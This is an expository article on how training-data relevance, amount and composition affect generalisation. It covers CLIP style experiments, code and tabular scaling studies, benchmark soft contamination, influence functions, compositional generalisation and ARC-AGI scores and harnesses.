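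They then trained CLIP models on equal-sized sets of about 57 million images each. The table shows average percentage accuracy on the cleaned tests.

| Training set | Natural images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| LAION-Natural with 13 million images replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| LAION-Natural with 16 million images replaced by renditions | 38.6 | 42.1 |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0 | 39.6 |

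The model trained without renditions was less than half as accurate on renditions as the one trained on the random sample. The missing renditions may not explain the whole gap, because LAION-Natural also lacks the ambiguous images, some of which contain drawings. The training set in the second row has no ambiguous images either, so comparing it with LAION-Natural avoids this problem. Replacing 13 million natural images with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on natural images by 0.7 points.

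On most rendition tests, a model trained only on natural images had about 0.4 times the accuracy of a model trained on an equally large random sample of LAION, and this ratio stayed about the same from 4 million to 57 million images. If more photographs gradually taught CLIP to understand drawings, the ratio should have risen with dataset size. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect the result to hold for larger datasets, and conclude that web-scale training only creates an illusion of generalisation to new styles. The largest dataset they tried was only about 14 times the size of the smallest, so their prediction for several hundred million images or more is an extrapolation, though the ratio showed no sign of changing within the range tested.

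"Illusion" seems slightly too strong. The model trained only on natural images still got 17.8% of renditions right, and most of the tests had hundreds of possible classes, so guessing would rarely succeed. Models that started with more natural images also needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions, presumably because they had already learned what the objects look like and only had to learn how people draw them. But a small number of renditions raised that accuracy more than a much larger number of extra natural images did.

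### Why both results can be right

The two experiments seem to conflict. In the first, CLIP kept most of its skill with sketches after losing the training images most like the test. In the second, it lost more than half of its accuracy on renditions. The researchers treat the second result as a direct challenge to the first, and their classifiers show how both results came about. After the first experiment removed close matches to any of the six tests, at least 11 million renditions remained, including about three quarters of those the classifiers could confidently identify in the original 200 million images.

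So the results conflict only if relevance means close resemblance to a particular test image. A sketch of a teapot doesn't look much like a sketch of a dog, and its correct label is different. But it can still help a model recognise the dog, because it shows how a few lines stand for the edges of a solid object. If the model has also seen thousands of photographs of dogs, it may be able to combine what it learned from both. This was still possible in the first experiment but not in the second.

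Ben-David and colleagues' bound gives the same prediction. Without sketches in training, classifiers that agree on every photograph can label sketches completely differently, so the distance between source and target is large. Training on a sketch of a teapot rules out some of these classifiers, even if the training data has no sketches of dogs.

No experiment has shown directly how much of the 30-point advantage on sketches in the first study came from the remaining renditions. That would require removing all of them from the same training set of nearly 190 million images and retraining. LAION-Natural is smaller, and the researchers didn't check whether it contains the same mix of objects as LAION-Rendition. But accuracy on natural images was nearly identical after the replacement, so a change in the mix of objects is unlikely to have caused the 23-point difference on renditions.

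### Mixing sources of different value

Developers rarely remove data from a web collection by style. More often, they have to decide whether to use all the collections they have. In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) trained CLIP models on captioned images from six sources: the photo site Flickr, the stock-photo agency Shutterstock, Wikipedia, Reddit, and two web collections called LAION and Conceptual Captions. Most of the training sets had between 5 million and 15 million images.

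No source of training images was best for every test. At a given accuracy on ImageNet, models trained on Shutterstock images did best on sketches, and models trained on Reddit images did best on ObjectNet, a test with objects in unusual positions and against unusual backgrounds. Models trained on carefully curated sources, such as Wikipedia, didn't necessarily do better than models trained on barely filtered ones.

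These comparisons use effective robustness, which is how well a model does on a shifted test relative to what its ImageNet accuracy would predict. Models trained on different amounts of data from one source fall close to a line when their accuracy on the shifted test is plotted against their accuracy on ImageNet. Adding data from the same source moves a model further along that line, while changing the source moves it to a different line.

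Nguyen and colleagues report that mixing training images from two sources diluted the robustness of the better source. They trained models on 7.5 million images from Flickr and 7.5 million from LAION. On both sketches and renditions, the line for these models fell between the lines for models trained on 15 million images from just one source. Models trained on all 30 million images from the two sources fell on almost the same line as those trained on the half-size mixture. When the researchers varied the proportions within a total of 15 million, the line shifted smoothly from one source's line to the other's.

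Despite the dilution, the 30 million images were not necessarily worse than 15 million in every respect, because a larger set can raise accuracy on both ordinary and unusual images by moving the model along its line. But the extra images from the less suitable source didn't reduce the gap between the two accuracies. To reduce it, the developer would have done better to add more images from the better source.

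The dilution also fits the results for renditions. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues replaced natural images with renditions, accuracy on renditions rose because the added images were better training data for that test. Flickr images diluted the benefit of LAION on the same kind of test because they were less suitable for it. Whether a mixture helps therefore depends on the starting data and the test, which makes it hard to choose a mixture without knowing what inputs the model will receive.

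### An exchange rate between text and code

Neither set of experiments says how many examples of one kind are worth one example of another. In *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021), Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI measured such an exchange rate for language models. They trained some models on Python code from scratch and others on English text first and then on Python. They defined the effective data transferred, D_T, as the additional amount of Python that a model trained from scratch would have needed to predict Python equally well. When Python was scarce, this amount followed the formula

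D_T ≈ k × D_F^α × N^β

D_F is the number of characters of Python the model was trained on after the text, and N is the number of model parameters. For English text, k was about 19,000, α was 0.18 and β was 0.38.

Take a model with 100 million parameters and a million characters of Python. The formula gives

D_T ≈ 19,000 × 12.0 × 1,096 ≈ 250 million characters

so having learned English first is worth 250 times the Python that the developer actually has. With 100 million characters of Python, D_T rises to about 570 million, which is less than six times what the developer has. Text is thus an excellent substitute when code is scarce and a much less important one when code is plentiful. Hernandez and colleagues even found that small models with ample Python could end up worse for having started with text.

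Repeating the measurement with a mixture of half text and half code in other programming languages gave a k of about 210,000 and an α of 0.096. With these values, the same model with a million characters of Python would gain the equivalent of about 870 million characters, roughly three and a half times as much as from text alone. Code in other languages is closer to Python than English is, and this ratio measures the difference.

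The formula has no term for the amount of English, so a developer can't use it to estimate how much another billion words of text would help. In theory, the transfer exponent provides that estimate. The formula also predicts performance only on ordinary Python, after some training on Python, and doesn't cover kinds of programs that the training set lacks.

### Ten million rows of ordinary records

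The CLIP experiments date from 2022 to 2024 and the formula for code from 2021, and developers now train much larger models. A more recent test, on a different kind of data, gives considerable support to the argument for amount. In *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML*, Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko (2026) used tables where each row is one case, such as a flight or a bank transaction, and each column is a feature of that case. For each of eight prediction tasks, including delivery times, weather, flight delays and fraud, they trained models on 10,000 rows, then 20,000, and so on, up to a maximum of between 5 million and 10 million or more, depending on the task. They kept the features and the test the same throughout.

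In seven of the tasks, the test rows came from a later period than the training rows. For example, flight-delay models were trained on flights between 2016 and 2022 and predicted delays in 2024. In the eighth task, the test used new search queries, in a different mix from the training queries. For comparison, the researchers also tested models on held-out rows from the training period.

More rows improved performance on the shifted tests for most models and tasks, often up to the largest training set, but the size of the gain varied widely. With XGBoost, a standard program that combines many small decision trees, going from 10,000 rows to the full set reduced the error by 13% on weather, 3% on delivery times and only about a third of one per cent on a financial markets task. In fraud detection, average precision, which measures how well a model ranks fraudulent transactions above honest ones,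 nearly tripled from 0.029 to 0.085.

The researchers fitted the errors with the formula

error = a × (N / 10,000)^(−b) + c

where N is the number of rows. For weather, b was about 0.18, so each doubling removed about 12% of the part of the error that depends on N. More rows never reduce c, which combines unpredictable variation with whatever mismatch remains between the two periods.

These results are good evidence that more data can help under a real distribution shift, though the shift was fairly mild. Flights in 2024 differ from those in the past in many small ways, but most still resemble thousands of earlier flights.

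The same study also found that the benefit was conditional. Developers usually choose settings, such as the size of a network and when to stop training, by what does best on a validation set, a group of examples kept out of training for this purpose. Rubachev and colleagues compared two kinds of validation set, using the same models and training rows. One came from the training period. The other was more like the test because it came from a later period or, for the search task, from the new mix of queries.

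With small training sets, it usually made little difference to performance on the shifted test whether the researchers chose a model's settings using rows from the training period or later rows. The choice began to matter at about a million rows. When they used later rows, performance on the shifted test generally held steady or improved as the training set grew. When they used rows from the training period, additional data could make a neural network better on that period and worse on the later one, most clearly for weather, flight delays and cooking times. Models built from decision trees were less affected, mostly showing smaller gains or a mild decline.

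Network size may be part of the explanation. The researchers trained 95,700 small neural networks with between about 10,000 and 10 million parameters. On rows from the training period, larger networks did better, and their advantage grew with the amount of data. On the shifted tests, going beyond about 100,000 parameters helped little for most tasks. A large network trained on millions of rows can presumably learn details that hold only for one period, and those details improve its score on a validation set from the same period.

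The validation sets were much smaller than the training sets. For weather, about 42,000 later rows determined the settings of models trained on as many as 13.5 million earlier rows. A set of relevant examples only 0.3% as large as the training set could therefore determine whether the training data helped or hurt.

Rubachev and colleagues made the shifts more severe and then tried training directly on these highly relevant rows. They restricted the weather models to training rows from a short stretch of late spring, with validation rows from June and a test in July. They restricted the flight models to rows from March to December 2020, during the pandemic. The weather models learned nothing about the other seasons, however many rows they received from that stretch of spring.

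The researchers gave the later rows to TabPFN v3.5, a pretrained model that uses the rows of a new table as examples in its prompt. When the prompt contained few older rows, adding 5,000 to 40,000 later rows improved its predictions substantially, and adding more later rows helped more. But as the number of older rows in the prompt grew, its predictions for the later period eventually got worse. A neural network that used the later rows only to choose its settings was generally more stable, and could still improve as the researchers added older rows. For choosing settings, 5,000 later rows were nearly as good as 40,000.

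## Searching training data for what a model had already seen

Retraining a model without certain examples is the most direct way to find out what they contributed, but each comparison requires a new training run, and few research groups can afford many runs for a large model. Searching the training data (the corpus) of a finished model is cheaper. Researchers note which test questions the model gets right and search the corpus for material related to each question. If the model succeeds mainly where the corpus has related material, that material probably helped.

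The search alone gives only a correlation, because things that are common on the web, such as pizzas, may also be easy to recognise. It also requires access to the training data, which most developers of leading models keep private, so nearly all of this research uses open collections and models trained on them.

### Counting concepts in captions and images

Researchers often describe CLIP's results on standard tests as "zero-shot". Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, asked whether the concepts in those tests were new to the models. They listed 4,029 concepts from 27 test sets, including class names and the nouns in captions, and counted each one in five collections of captioned images. One program searched the captions for the concept's name, and another looked for the concept in the images. An image and its caption counted only if both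 programs found the concept, because captions often describe something the image doesn't show.

Across 10 CLIP models and 24 image generators, performance rose by a roughly constant amount with each tenfold increase in the number of training images showing a concept. The table shows average accuracy in per cent for four CLIP models with the same design. Its columns group concepts by that number of images.

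| Training collection | 0 | 1–10 | 10–100 | 100–1,000 | 1,000–10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-3M (3 million images) | 4.3 | 12.0 | 17.2 | 27.5 | 39.2 |
| CC-12M (12 million) | 16.5 | 25.6 | 32.1 | 45.7 | 57.1 |
| YFCC-15M (15 million) | 20.8 | 25.1 | 29.7 | 38.7 | 46.0 |
| LAION-400M (400 million) | 51.8 | 52.1 | 57.1 | 61.3 | 70.7 |

Within one collection, the relation is roughly

accuracy ≈ a + b × log₁₀(count)

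For LAION-400M, b is about 6 percentage points. Suppose a certain bird appears in 30 of the 400 million images. Average accuracy is 57% for concepts that rare and 71% for concepts a hundred times as common. By this relation, a developer who wants the extra 14 points needs about 3,000 pictures of the bird. She could search specifically for the 2,970 additional pictures, or collect 40 billion web images of the usual kind, at 30 birds per 400 million.

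This calculation may be too pessimistic about the larger collection. The formula compares different concepts within one collection and doesn't follow a single concept as the collection grows. Average accuracy on concepts with 1 to 10 images was 25.6% for CC-12M but 52.1% for LAION-400M. The second figure is about the same as CC-12M's accuracy on concepts with roughly a thousand images. The comparison is rough because the two groups contain different concepts, but such a large difference suggests that hundreds of millions of images of other things help a model recognise things it has rarely seen, perhaps by teaching it what birds look like in general.

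The column for concepts with a count of zero is harder to interpret. Udandarao and colleagues point out that accuracy is lower for these concepts. That is true of the three smaller collections, but in LAION-400M accuracy was about the same as for concepts with 1 to 10 images, and two CLIP models of other designs did slightly better on the zero-count concepts. Either these models recognised things missing from their training data, or the search overlooked them. The researchers left zero counts out of their main results because they are unreliable. A caption may use another name for the concept, and the image program may miss an object. Finding nothing in 400 million images is therefore weak evidence that a concept is new to the model.

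Two checks support the main trend. The researchers used Mayilvahanan and colleagues' method to remove the 50 million images most similar to the tests from a collection of 200 million, then retrained. Accuracy fell, but common concepts still did better than rare ones. The trend also appeared in a model trained entirely on computer-generated images and captions. Neither check changed the count of one concept while keeping everything else the same, which would directly test whether frequency causes the difference.

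Udandarao and colleagues also built a test from 290 of the rarest concepts, including eggnog and the wormsnake. All 40 CLIP models they tried did worse on it than on ImageNet. The model in the bottom row of the table, for example, scored 67.0% on ImageNet and 39.1% on the rare concepts. Rarity may not explain the whole difference, since many of the concepts are animal species or aircraft models that closely resemble one another. The difference was also smaller for larger models. Among models trained on the same 2 billion images, the smallest scored 70.2% on ImageNet and 44.2% on the rare concepts, a gap of 26 points, while the largest scored 80.1% and 63.5%, a gap of 17 points.

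Counts also matter for facts in text. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) studied relations such as the one between a country and its capital in OLMo, a family of language models with public training data. It tested whether a single simple formula could turn a model's internal representation of the first item into that of the second, which would suggest that the model had a clear grasp of the relation. Such a formula was very likely to exist once the paired items had appeared together often enough on average, even early in training. How often the pairs had appeared mattered more than how far training had gone.

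### Reworded test problems

A test can contain problems that are new in wording but not in substance. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched training data for semantic duplicates, items that set the same task as a test problem, or a more general one, in different words. Someone who learns to solve the duplicate can also solve the test problem. One problem in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises, is to write a function that flattens a list containing other lists. The researchers found a function in the training data that does the same job with different names and a different method.

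Researchers searched the training data of Olmo 3, a later model in the OLMo family, including all the later training stages and a random 1% of the pretraining text. For each test problem, they used embeddings to find the closest training items and asked a language model to judge whether these were duplicates. Every MBPP problem had at least one duplicate, as did 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a site for programming contests. The standard filters for removing test problems from training data missed nearly all of these duplicates because they work by matching strings of text. The best single filter caught 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates.

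Spiesberger and colleagues call their figures lower bounds because they searched only part of the data and the judge missed some duplicates. But the judge also wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of the non-duplicates in a hand-checked sample. Each problem had hundreds of candidates, so a few such errors could make it seem to have a duplicate when it had none, although a second, stronger judge rechecked the accepted pairs. This hardly affects the MBPP figure, because about 40% of the closest matches were duplicates, but it makes the CodeForces figure less certain.

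To test the effect of duplicates, the researchers split each of three benchmarks in half and gave Olmo 3 extra training on duplicates of one half. MuSR tests multi-step reasoning about stories, and ZebraLogic consists of logic puzzles. The table shows percentage accuracy on problems not duplicated in the extra training data.

| Extra training data | MuSR | ZebraLogic | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0 | 36.9 | 46.4 |
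| Exact copies of other test problems | 87.3 | 43.4 | 48.8 |
| Reworded versions of other test problems | 86.0 to 87.9 | 28.4 to 36.8 | 53.6 |
| Closest training items that were not duplicates | 65.3 to 68.6 | 22.9 | 48.8 |

Training on reworded versions of half the MuSR problems raised accuracy on the other half by up to 22 points, as much as on the reworded half. The model had learned something about MuSR problems in general, not just the answers to particular ones. On MBPP, training on exact copies mostly helped with the copied problems, raising accuracy on them by 17 points, while training on reworded versions raised accuracy on both halves by 7 to 9 points. Each half of MBPP had only 210 problems, so some of the gain on the half without duplicates may be due to luck.

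Reworded ZebraLogic puzzles didn't help, and the most heavily altered ones made the model worse. The researchers suspect that these had drifted too far from the originals. ZebraLogic was also a poor place to look for new learning, because Olmo 3's training data already contained exact copies of about half of the benchmark. (The Olmo team has since corrected this.)

In a more realistic experiment, the researchers mixed 500 reworded MuSR problems into 9,500 ordinary training examples. Each problem in one half of the benchmark had four duplicates, a rate of 4 in 10,000 that matched their estimate for MBPP in Olmo's real data. By the end of training, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half than the same models trained without duplicates. For Olmo, this was partly because the model without duplicates got worse during training.

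### Close in embedding space, but not relevant

The bottom row of the table shows that a text can resemble a test problem without being relevant to it. An embedding tends to place texts near each other when they share a topic, a vocabulary or a format, but the same steps may not solve both problems. Most of the closest non-duplicate matches to ZebraLogic problems were logic puzzles of the same type, but far easier. After training on these matches, the model's accuracy fell from 36.9% to 22.9%, presumably because it had practised methods that work for easy puzzles and fail on hard ones. Semantic duplicates, which did help, may share few words with the test problem but call for the same method.

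The comparison has weaknesses. Olmo's data contained nothing much like MuSR. Even the closest items had a cosine similarity of only about 0.4, which makes their failure to help less surprising. MBPP had much closer matches, but there the duplicates beat the non-duplicates by only 5 points, which could be luck. The duplicates also came with worked solutions from a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, and the researchers found that a better teacher produced larger gains, so some of the benefit may come from those solutions.

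Similarity still helped find relevant items. Among the closest matches, the share of true duplicates rose from almost nothing at the lowest similarities to 60–85% at similarities above 0.8.

Spiesberger and colleagues describe the gains as shallow generalisation, meaning that they extend to other problems in the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks. The evidence that they don't extend to related benchmarks is thin. The related benchmark for MuSR was TrueDetective, where Olmo 3 scored 28% and random guessing would score about 24%. A model that is close to guessing may improve somewhat without its score rising. For ZebraLogic, the researchers used ARC-Challenge, which consists of science questions. The best-matched pair was MBPP and HumanEval, which are both sets of Python problems. Training on reworded MBPP problems raised the HumanEval score from 55.3% to 67.0%, a larger gain than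 on MBPP itself. The researchers acknowledge that their control benchmarks are imperfect.

A secret test can still be full of familiar types of problem. In *Benchmark Contamination* (2026), Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato classify the ways training can inflate a score, and one case is a new problem built on an old template. They suggest changing names and numbers or adding irrelevant details, then reporting how much the score changes. Some benchmark designers try to avoid familiar material altogether. For many users, though, familiar templates are no drawback. Spiesberger and colleagues mention the objection that developers can aim to include every common task in the training data, in which case a model may be very useful even if its generalisation is shallow.

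### Documents that show a method

A corpus search can also start from the model's answer and work back to the documents that made it more likely. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues did this in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) for two models from Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They asked each model 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones, such as finding the slope of a line, and searched 5 million documents from the models' training data.

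The exact way to measure a document's influence is to remove it, retrain the model and see how the answer changes. That is impossible for millions of documents, so the researchers used an approximation called an influence function:

influence = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

Here θ is the model's parameters, x is the document, L is the training loss and f is the log probability the model gives its answer. The last term, ∇L, describes how training on the document pushes the parameters. H describes how steeply the loss over all the training data rises as the parameters move in each direction, so H⁻¹ shrinks the push in directions where that loss would rise sharply. The first term, ∇f, measures how much the resulting change in the parameters affects the answer's probability. A document scores high if training on it makes the answer more likely.

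The answers to factual questions appeared in the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. The answers to mathematical questions almost never appeared there, even when they were elsewhere in the 5 million documents. The influential documents for slope questions often included a formula or code for calculating slopes. In three of the four combinations of model and mathematical task, a document that helped with one question also tended to help with others of the same type, even when the numbers differed. Factual questions showed no such pattern, since a page about the height of Everest doesn't help with a question about another subject.

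Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models learned procedures from documents and applied them to new numbers, instead of retrieving stored answers. This supports the argument that models learn general rules from large and varied data. It also means that a page of code can be highly relevant to a question it doesn't resemble, and that developers may not need to cover every case.

The evidence is indirect, because the scores depend on several approximations. In a partial check, the researchers took the data for a smaller training stage, removed the documents with the greatest estimated influence, and retrained. Accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same number of documents at random. The questions were also easy enough that the models could usually answer them, and the 5 million documents were a small sample of the training data.

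Spiesberger and colleagues count more general versions of a task as semantic duplicates, so a document that explains how to calculate a slope comes close to their definition of a duplicate of a slope question. Both studies found that a model can learn a method from one text and use it on another problem, and they differ mainly in how they judge this. Learning to find slopes from a formula is real generalisation compared with memorising answers, but it is narrow compared with reasoning well about anything. Ruis and colleagues traced procedures only within single types of question, so their results don't show how much a method for slopes helps with, say, a probability problem.

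*Procedural Pretraining* (2026) offers some evidence that methods can help more widely. The researchers trained language models first on data that follow fixed procedures but have no everyday meaning, and then on ordinary text, code or mathematics. The early training helped the models learn from the ordinary data, so the first examples were relevant to learning from English prose even though they looked nothing like it.

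### Building a new case from familiar parts

A model can also handle something its training data lacked by recombining things it has seen. Even a short list of objects has far more combinations than any collection could contain. Two common sets of captioned photographs together contain 945 nouns, which form about 446,000 pairs and 140 million triples. A model that learns each object separately needs examples of only 945 things, rather than an enormous corpus that covers every combination.

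Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, tested this with those nouns and photographs. Some of them had also worked on Udandarao and colleagues' study, which had counted concepts only one at a time. For each CLIP model, they looked for captions whose objects had all appeared in its training data but never all together. The model succeeded if it ranked the right photograph for the caption among its top ten.

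The models did about as well on new combinations as on familiar ones. How well they did depended on how common the individual objects were, which the researchers summarised with the geometric mean of the counts. For two objects with counts f₁ and f₂, this is

average count = √(f₁ × f₂)

Suppose the training data has a million images of bicycles and 100 of accordions, but none with both. The geometric mean of the two counts is 10,000. Making either object ten times as common raises the mean to about 31,600, but this takes 9 million more bicycle images or 900 more accordion images. Wiedemer and colleagues therefore see the rarer object as the bottleneck and recommend balancing how often objects appear.

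Some of the combinations were only partly new. A caption with three objects counted as new if the three had never appeared together, even if each pair had. The search may also have missed images that contained all three objects.

### How one example can be enough

In *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025) showed that a part may need to appear only once in the training data. They trained small neural networks to add up the values of three images, most of them handwritten digits. They also included ten unfamiliar characters, each with a value from 0 to 9, and showed each one in a single training example.

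A network that has already learned the digits can work out a new character's value from one example. If a 3, a 5 and the character add up to 15, the character must be worth 7. If another example shows that a second character is worth 4, the network can add the two characters and a 2 to get 13, even though no earlier example contained both characters. The many ordinary digits are essential, because without them the network couldn't subtract the 3 and the 5.

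In the tests, two of the rare characters appeared together. A network that processed each image separately and then added the results had a loss of 0.18, which is low for this task. The tests used the same images of the characters as training, so the network had to combine them in a new way but didn't have to recognise new drawings. The researchers also made the digit 9 rare. Its test images were new, and networks of this kind still did well.

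### When recombination fails

The most obvious failure occurs when a part is missing from the training data. A network that has never seen a character has no value to add for it. Two rare characters that had only appeared together would cause a similar problem, because the network could learn their sum but not how to divide it between them. However many examples of the pair it had, it would still need one with just one of the two characters.

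The design of the network also matters. Zhou and colleagues used the same examples to train another network, which mixed the three images together from its first layer. It fitted the training examples almost perfectly, but its loss on the new combinations was 23, more than a hundred times that of the network that kept the images separate.

Training settings can have a similar effect. Developers often use weight decay, which keeps parameters small and discourages a network from memorising individual examples. When Zhou and colleagues applied it strongly, the better network's loss on new combinations rose from 0.18 to 2.87, while its training loss hardly changed. The network had to memorise the rare characters before it could combine them, although memorising is often a sign of poor generalisation. Memorising also makes the network vulnerable to errors in its training data. If the only example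 of a character has the wrong total, the network learns the wrong value and uses it in every later sum, even if it has seen a thousand correct examples of another character, such as the digit 3.

Recombination is harder when the meaning depends on how the parts fit together. A program could find a photograph of a man and a dog by checking for each separately, but that check can't tell a man chasing a dog from a dog chasing a man, or a red cup beside a blue plate from a blue cup beside a red plate. Wiedemer and colleagues studied only which objects were present, and they warn that success may be less predictable when a model has to match several objects with their properties.

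Longer chains of steps give a model more chances to go wrong. If it gets each step right 90% of the time, and the errors are independent, it will get two steps right 81% of the time but ten steps only 35% of the time. Tax calculations are such chains. In *Reasoners or Translators?*, Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026) changed the numbers in tax rules and in the cases to which the rules apply, but kept the types of rule and the arithmetic the same. They concluded that familiarity with the original test had inflated language models' scores, and that the models' performance was unstable when the numbers changed. A system in which a language model only translated each case into logical facts, and a conventional program applied the rules, was more robust. However, people had already written the tax rules in a form the program could run, an advantage the language models lacked.

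## Tests designed to be unlike the training data

Outsiders can't search the private training data of the leading models, but they can test these models on tasks designed to be unlike anything in it. The best-known attempt is a series of puzzle tests called ARC-AGI.

### Skill bought with experience

The AI researcher François Chollet set out the reasoning behind these tests in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that a high score on a task is weak evidence of general ability, because developers can produce skill with enough training data or enough built-in knowledge of the task. Suppose one program needs ten million practice games to reach a certain standard at a board game, and another needs fifty. They are then equally skilled, but if the rules change, the second may recover within another fifty games, while the first may need millions. Chollet therefore proposed measuring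 how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it knew at the start and how much experience it has had since.

Each task in his first test, now called ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of small coloured grids, before and after some transformation. The solver has to work out the rule, which is different in every task, and apply it to a new grid. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the winning program in the first public competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private tasks by trying combinations of hand-written operations. Training language models on more and more text did little to raise scores. Scores rose sharply only in late 2024, when models began to reason at length before answering.

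Leading models now solve nearly all of these tasks, but the foundation, which Chollet co-founded, suspects that some of this skill comes from training on large numbers of similar tasks. A developer could use a model to invent such tasks, solve them and check the solutions, then train on the successful reasoning and repeat this millions of times. Even the test's private tasks would then hardly be new to the trained model. As evidence, the foundation cites the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The test stores each colour as a number, and the model correctly matched 3 with green and 6 with magenta, although the prompt mentioned neither the test nor the colour code. The model had evidently learned from ARC material, but that doesn't prove that Google trained it on millions of invented tasks.

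A high score also doesn't require broad experience. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a 75-million-parameter network, tiny by current standards, that the company designed around the grid format and trained only on ARC data. The company reports that the network solved about 76% of the public evaluation tasks after just over four hours on one processor. It solved about 17% on ARC-AGI-2, which has the same format but more complicated rules.

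### How an ARC-AGI-3 game works

The foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It consists of 135 small games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. On each turn, the player presses one of a few keys or clicks on a cell. Nobody explains what the controls do or what counts as winning, so the player has to find out by trying things. The game waits for the player, so quick reactions don't matter. The first level is easy and shows the basics of the game, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

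The designers tried to keep the games unfamiliar. The games require only knowledge that nearly everyone has, such as that objects persist, that things fall and bounce, and that some objects pursue goals. They contain no words, digits or recognisable pictures, and no conventions such as green for "go". The designers also compared games by the length of the programs that solve them. If two games each need a 100-line program, but a single program of 100 lines or fewer can solve both, the games have too much in common.

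Only 25 of the games are public. The other 110 form two private sets of 55, which are harder and mostly use different mechanics. In ARC-AGI-2, public tasks outnumbered private ones by about ten to one, which gave developers plenty of relevant practice material.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two finished every level on their first attempt. The foundation bases its claim that humans can solve 100% of the games on this rule, so the claim doesn't mean that a typical person can. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

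The scoring takes account of how many actions a player needs. For each completed level,

level score = (h / a)²

Here a is the number of actions the model took and h is the number a fairly efficient human took on a first attempt. If h is 10, a model that takes 20 actions scores 25%, and one that takes 50 scores 4%. The foundation stops official runs at about five times the human count. The ratio h/a is capped at 1.15 so that a lucky exploit can't have too much effect on the results. Later levels carry more weight, and in a five-level game the first level is worth one fifteenth of the total. A model that matched human efficiency on the first level of every such game and then got stuck would score 6.7%.

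### Scores from March to November 2026

At release, every leading model scored below 1%. The table shows progress on the semi-private set, which the foundation uses to test commercial models. A harness is the program that connects a model to the game and controls how much of the earlier play remains available to the model.

| Model | Tested | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | Standard | 0.50% |
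| Claude Opus 5 | July | Standard | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | Not stated | 97.72% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November | Not stated | 99.09% |
| GPT-6.2 | November | Not stated | 100.00% |

The first figure is from April, when the foundation rescored the results. It had originally reported a best score of 0.37%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The July figure comes from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), and both September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize's *Results* lists the November scores with one figure per model and no harness, so they can't be compared directly with the 62.7%.

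Even the first three rows are not perfectly comparable, because the foundation reworded its prompt just before Claude Opus 4.8 set a record of 1.5%. The new prompt explicitly invited models to leave notes for later turns. The foundation didn't retest the six earlier models because of the cost, as ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* explains. The new wording may have helped a little, but the foundation had already told models in the original prompt that their whole reply would carry over to the next turn. The new wording is unlikely to account for a rise from 0.50% to 62.7%.

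### What the model can remember during the test

In July, OpenAI investigated why its GPT-5.6 Sol model was playing so badly. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work the game out again every turn. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

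OpenAI reran the public games with two settings that its own products use. One keeps the model's private reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises older history instead of deleting it. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. On the semi-private games, the Provider Adapter, which uses both features, also raised GPT-6 Astra's best score, from 62.7% to 99.9%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra still scored 96.7% with the adapter when Astra's reasoning effort was set to "none", well above its score at maximum effort in the Standard harness.

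Each comparison uses the same trained model on the same set of games, so a difference in training can't explain the gain. The adapter lets the model keep more of what it learns while playing. A few dozen moves in the game at hand are about as relevant as experience can be, and they can partly substitute for examples that were missing from training. (OpenAI also trains its models to work with their reasoning retained. A harness that deletes it puts them in an unfamiliar situation of another kind, which may have lowered their scores too.)

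Chollet accepts general settings of this kind if every customer can use them and nobody developed them for the test, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He objects to harnesses built with knowledge of the games. An earlier experiment supports his distinction. Duke University researchers developed a harness around a few public games, and with it Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another.

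Exploration can also make up for missing experience, but it can take many steps. In a small preview competition in 2025, the winning entry trained a simple network during play to predict which actions would change the screen, and it completed 18 levels. The runner-up built a map of the screens it had reached. Both relied on searching widely enough to come across a solution. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) calculates that the competition's limits allowed up to 96,000 steps in a single game. That much trial and error is harmless in a simulation but would be too risky for a robot in a real kitchen.

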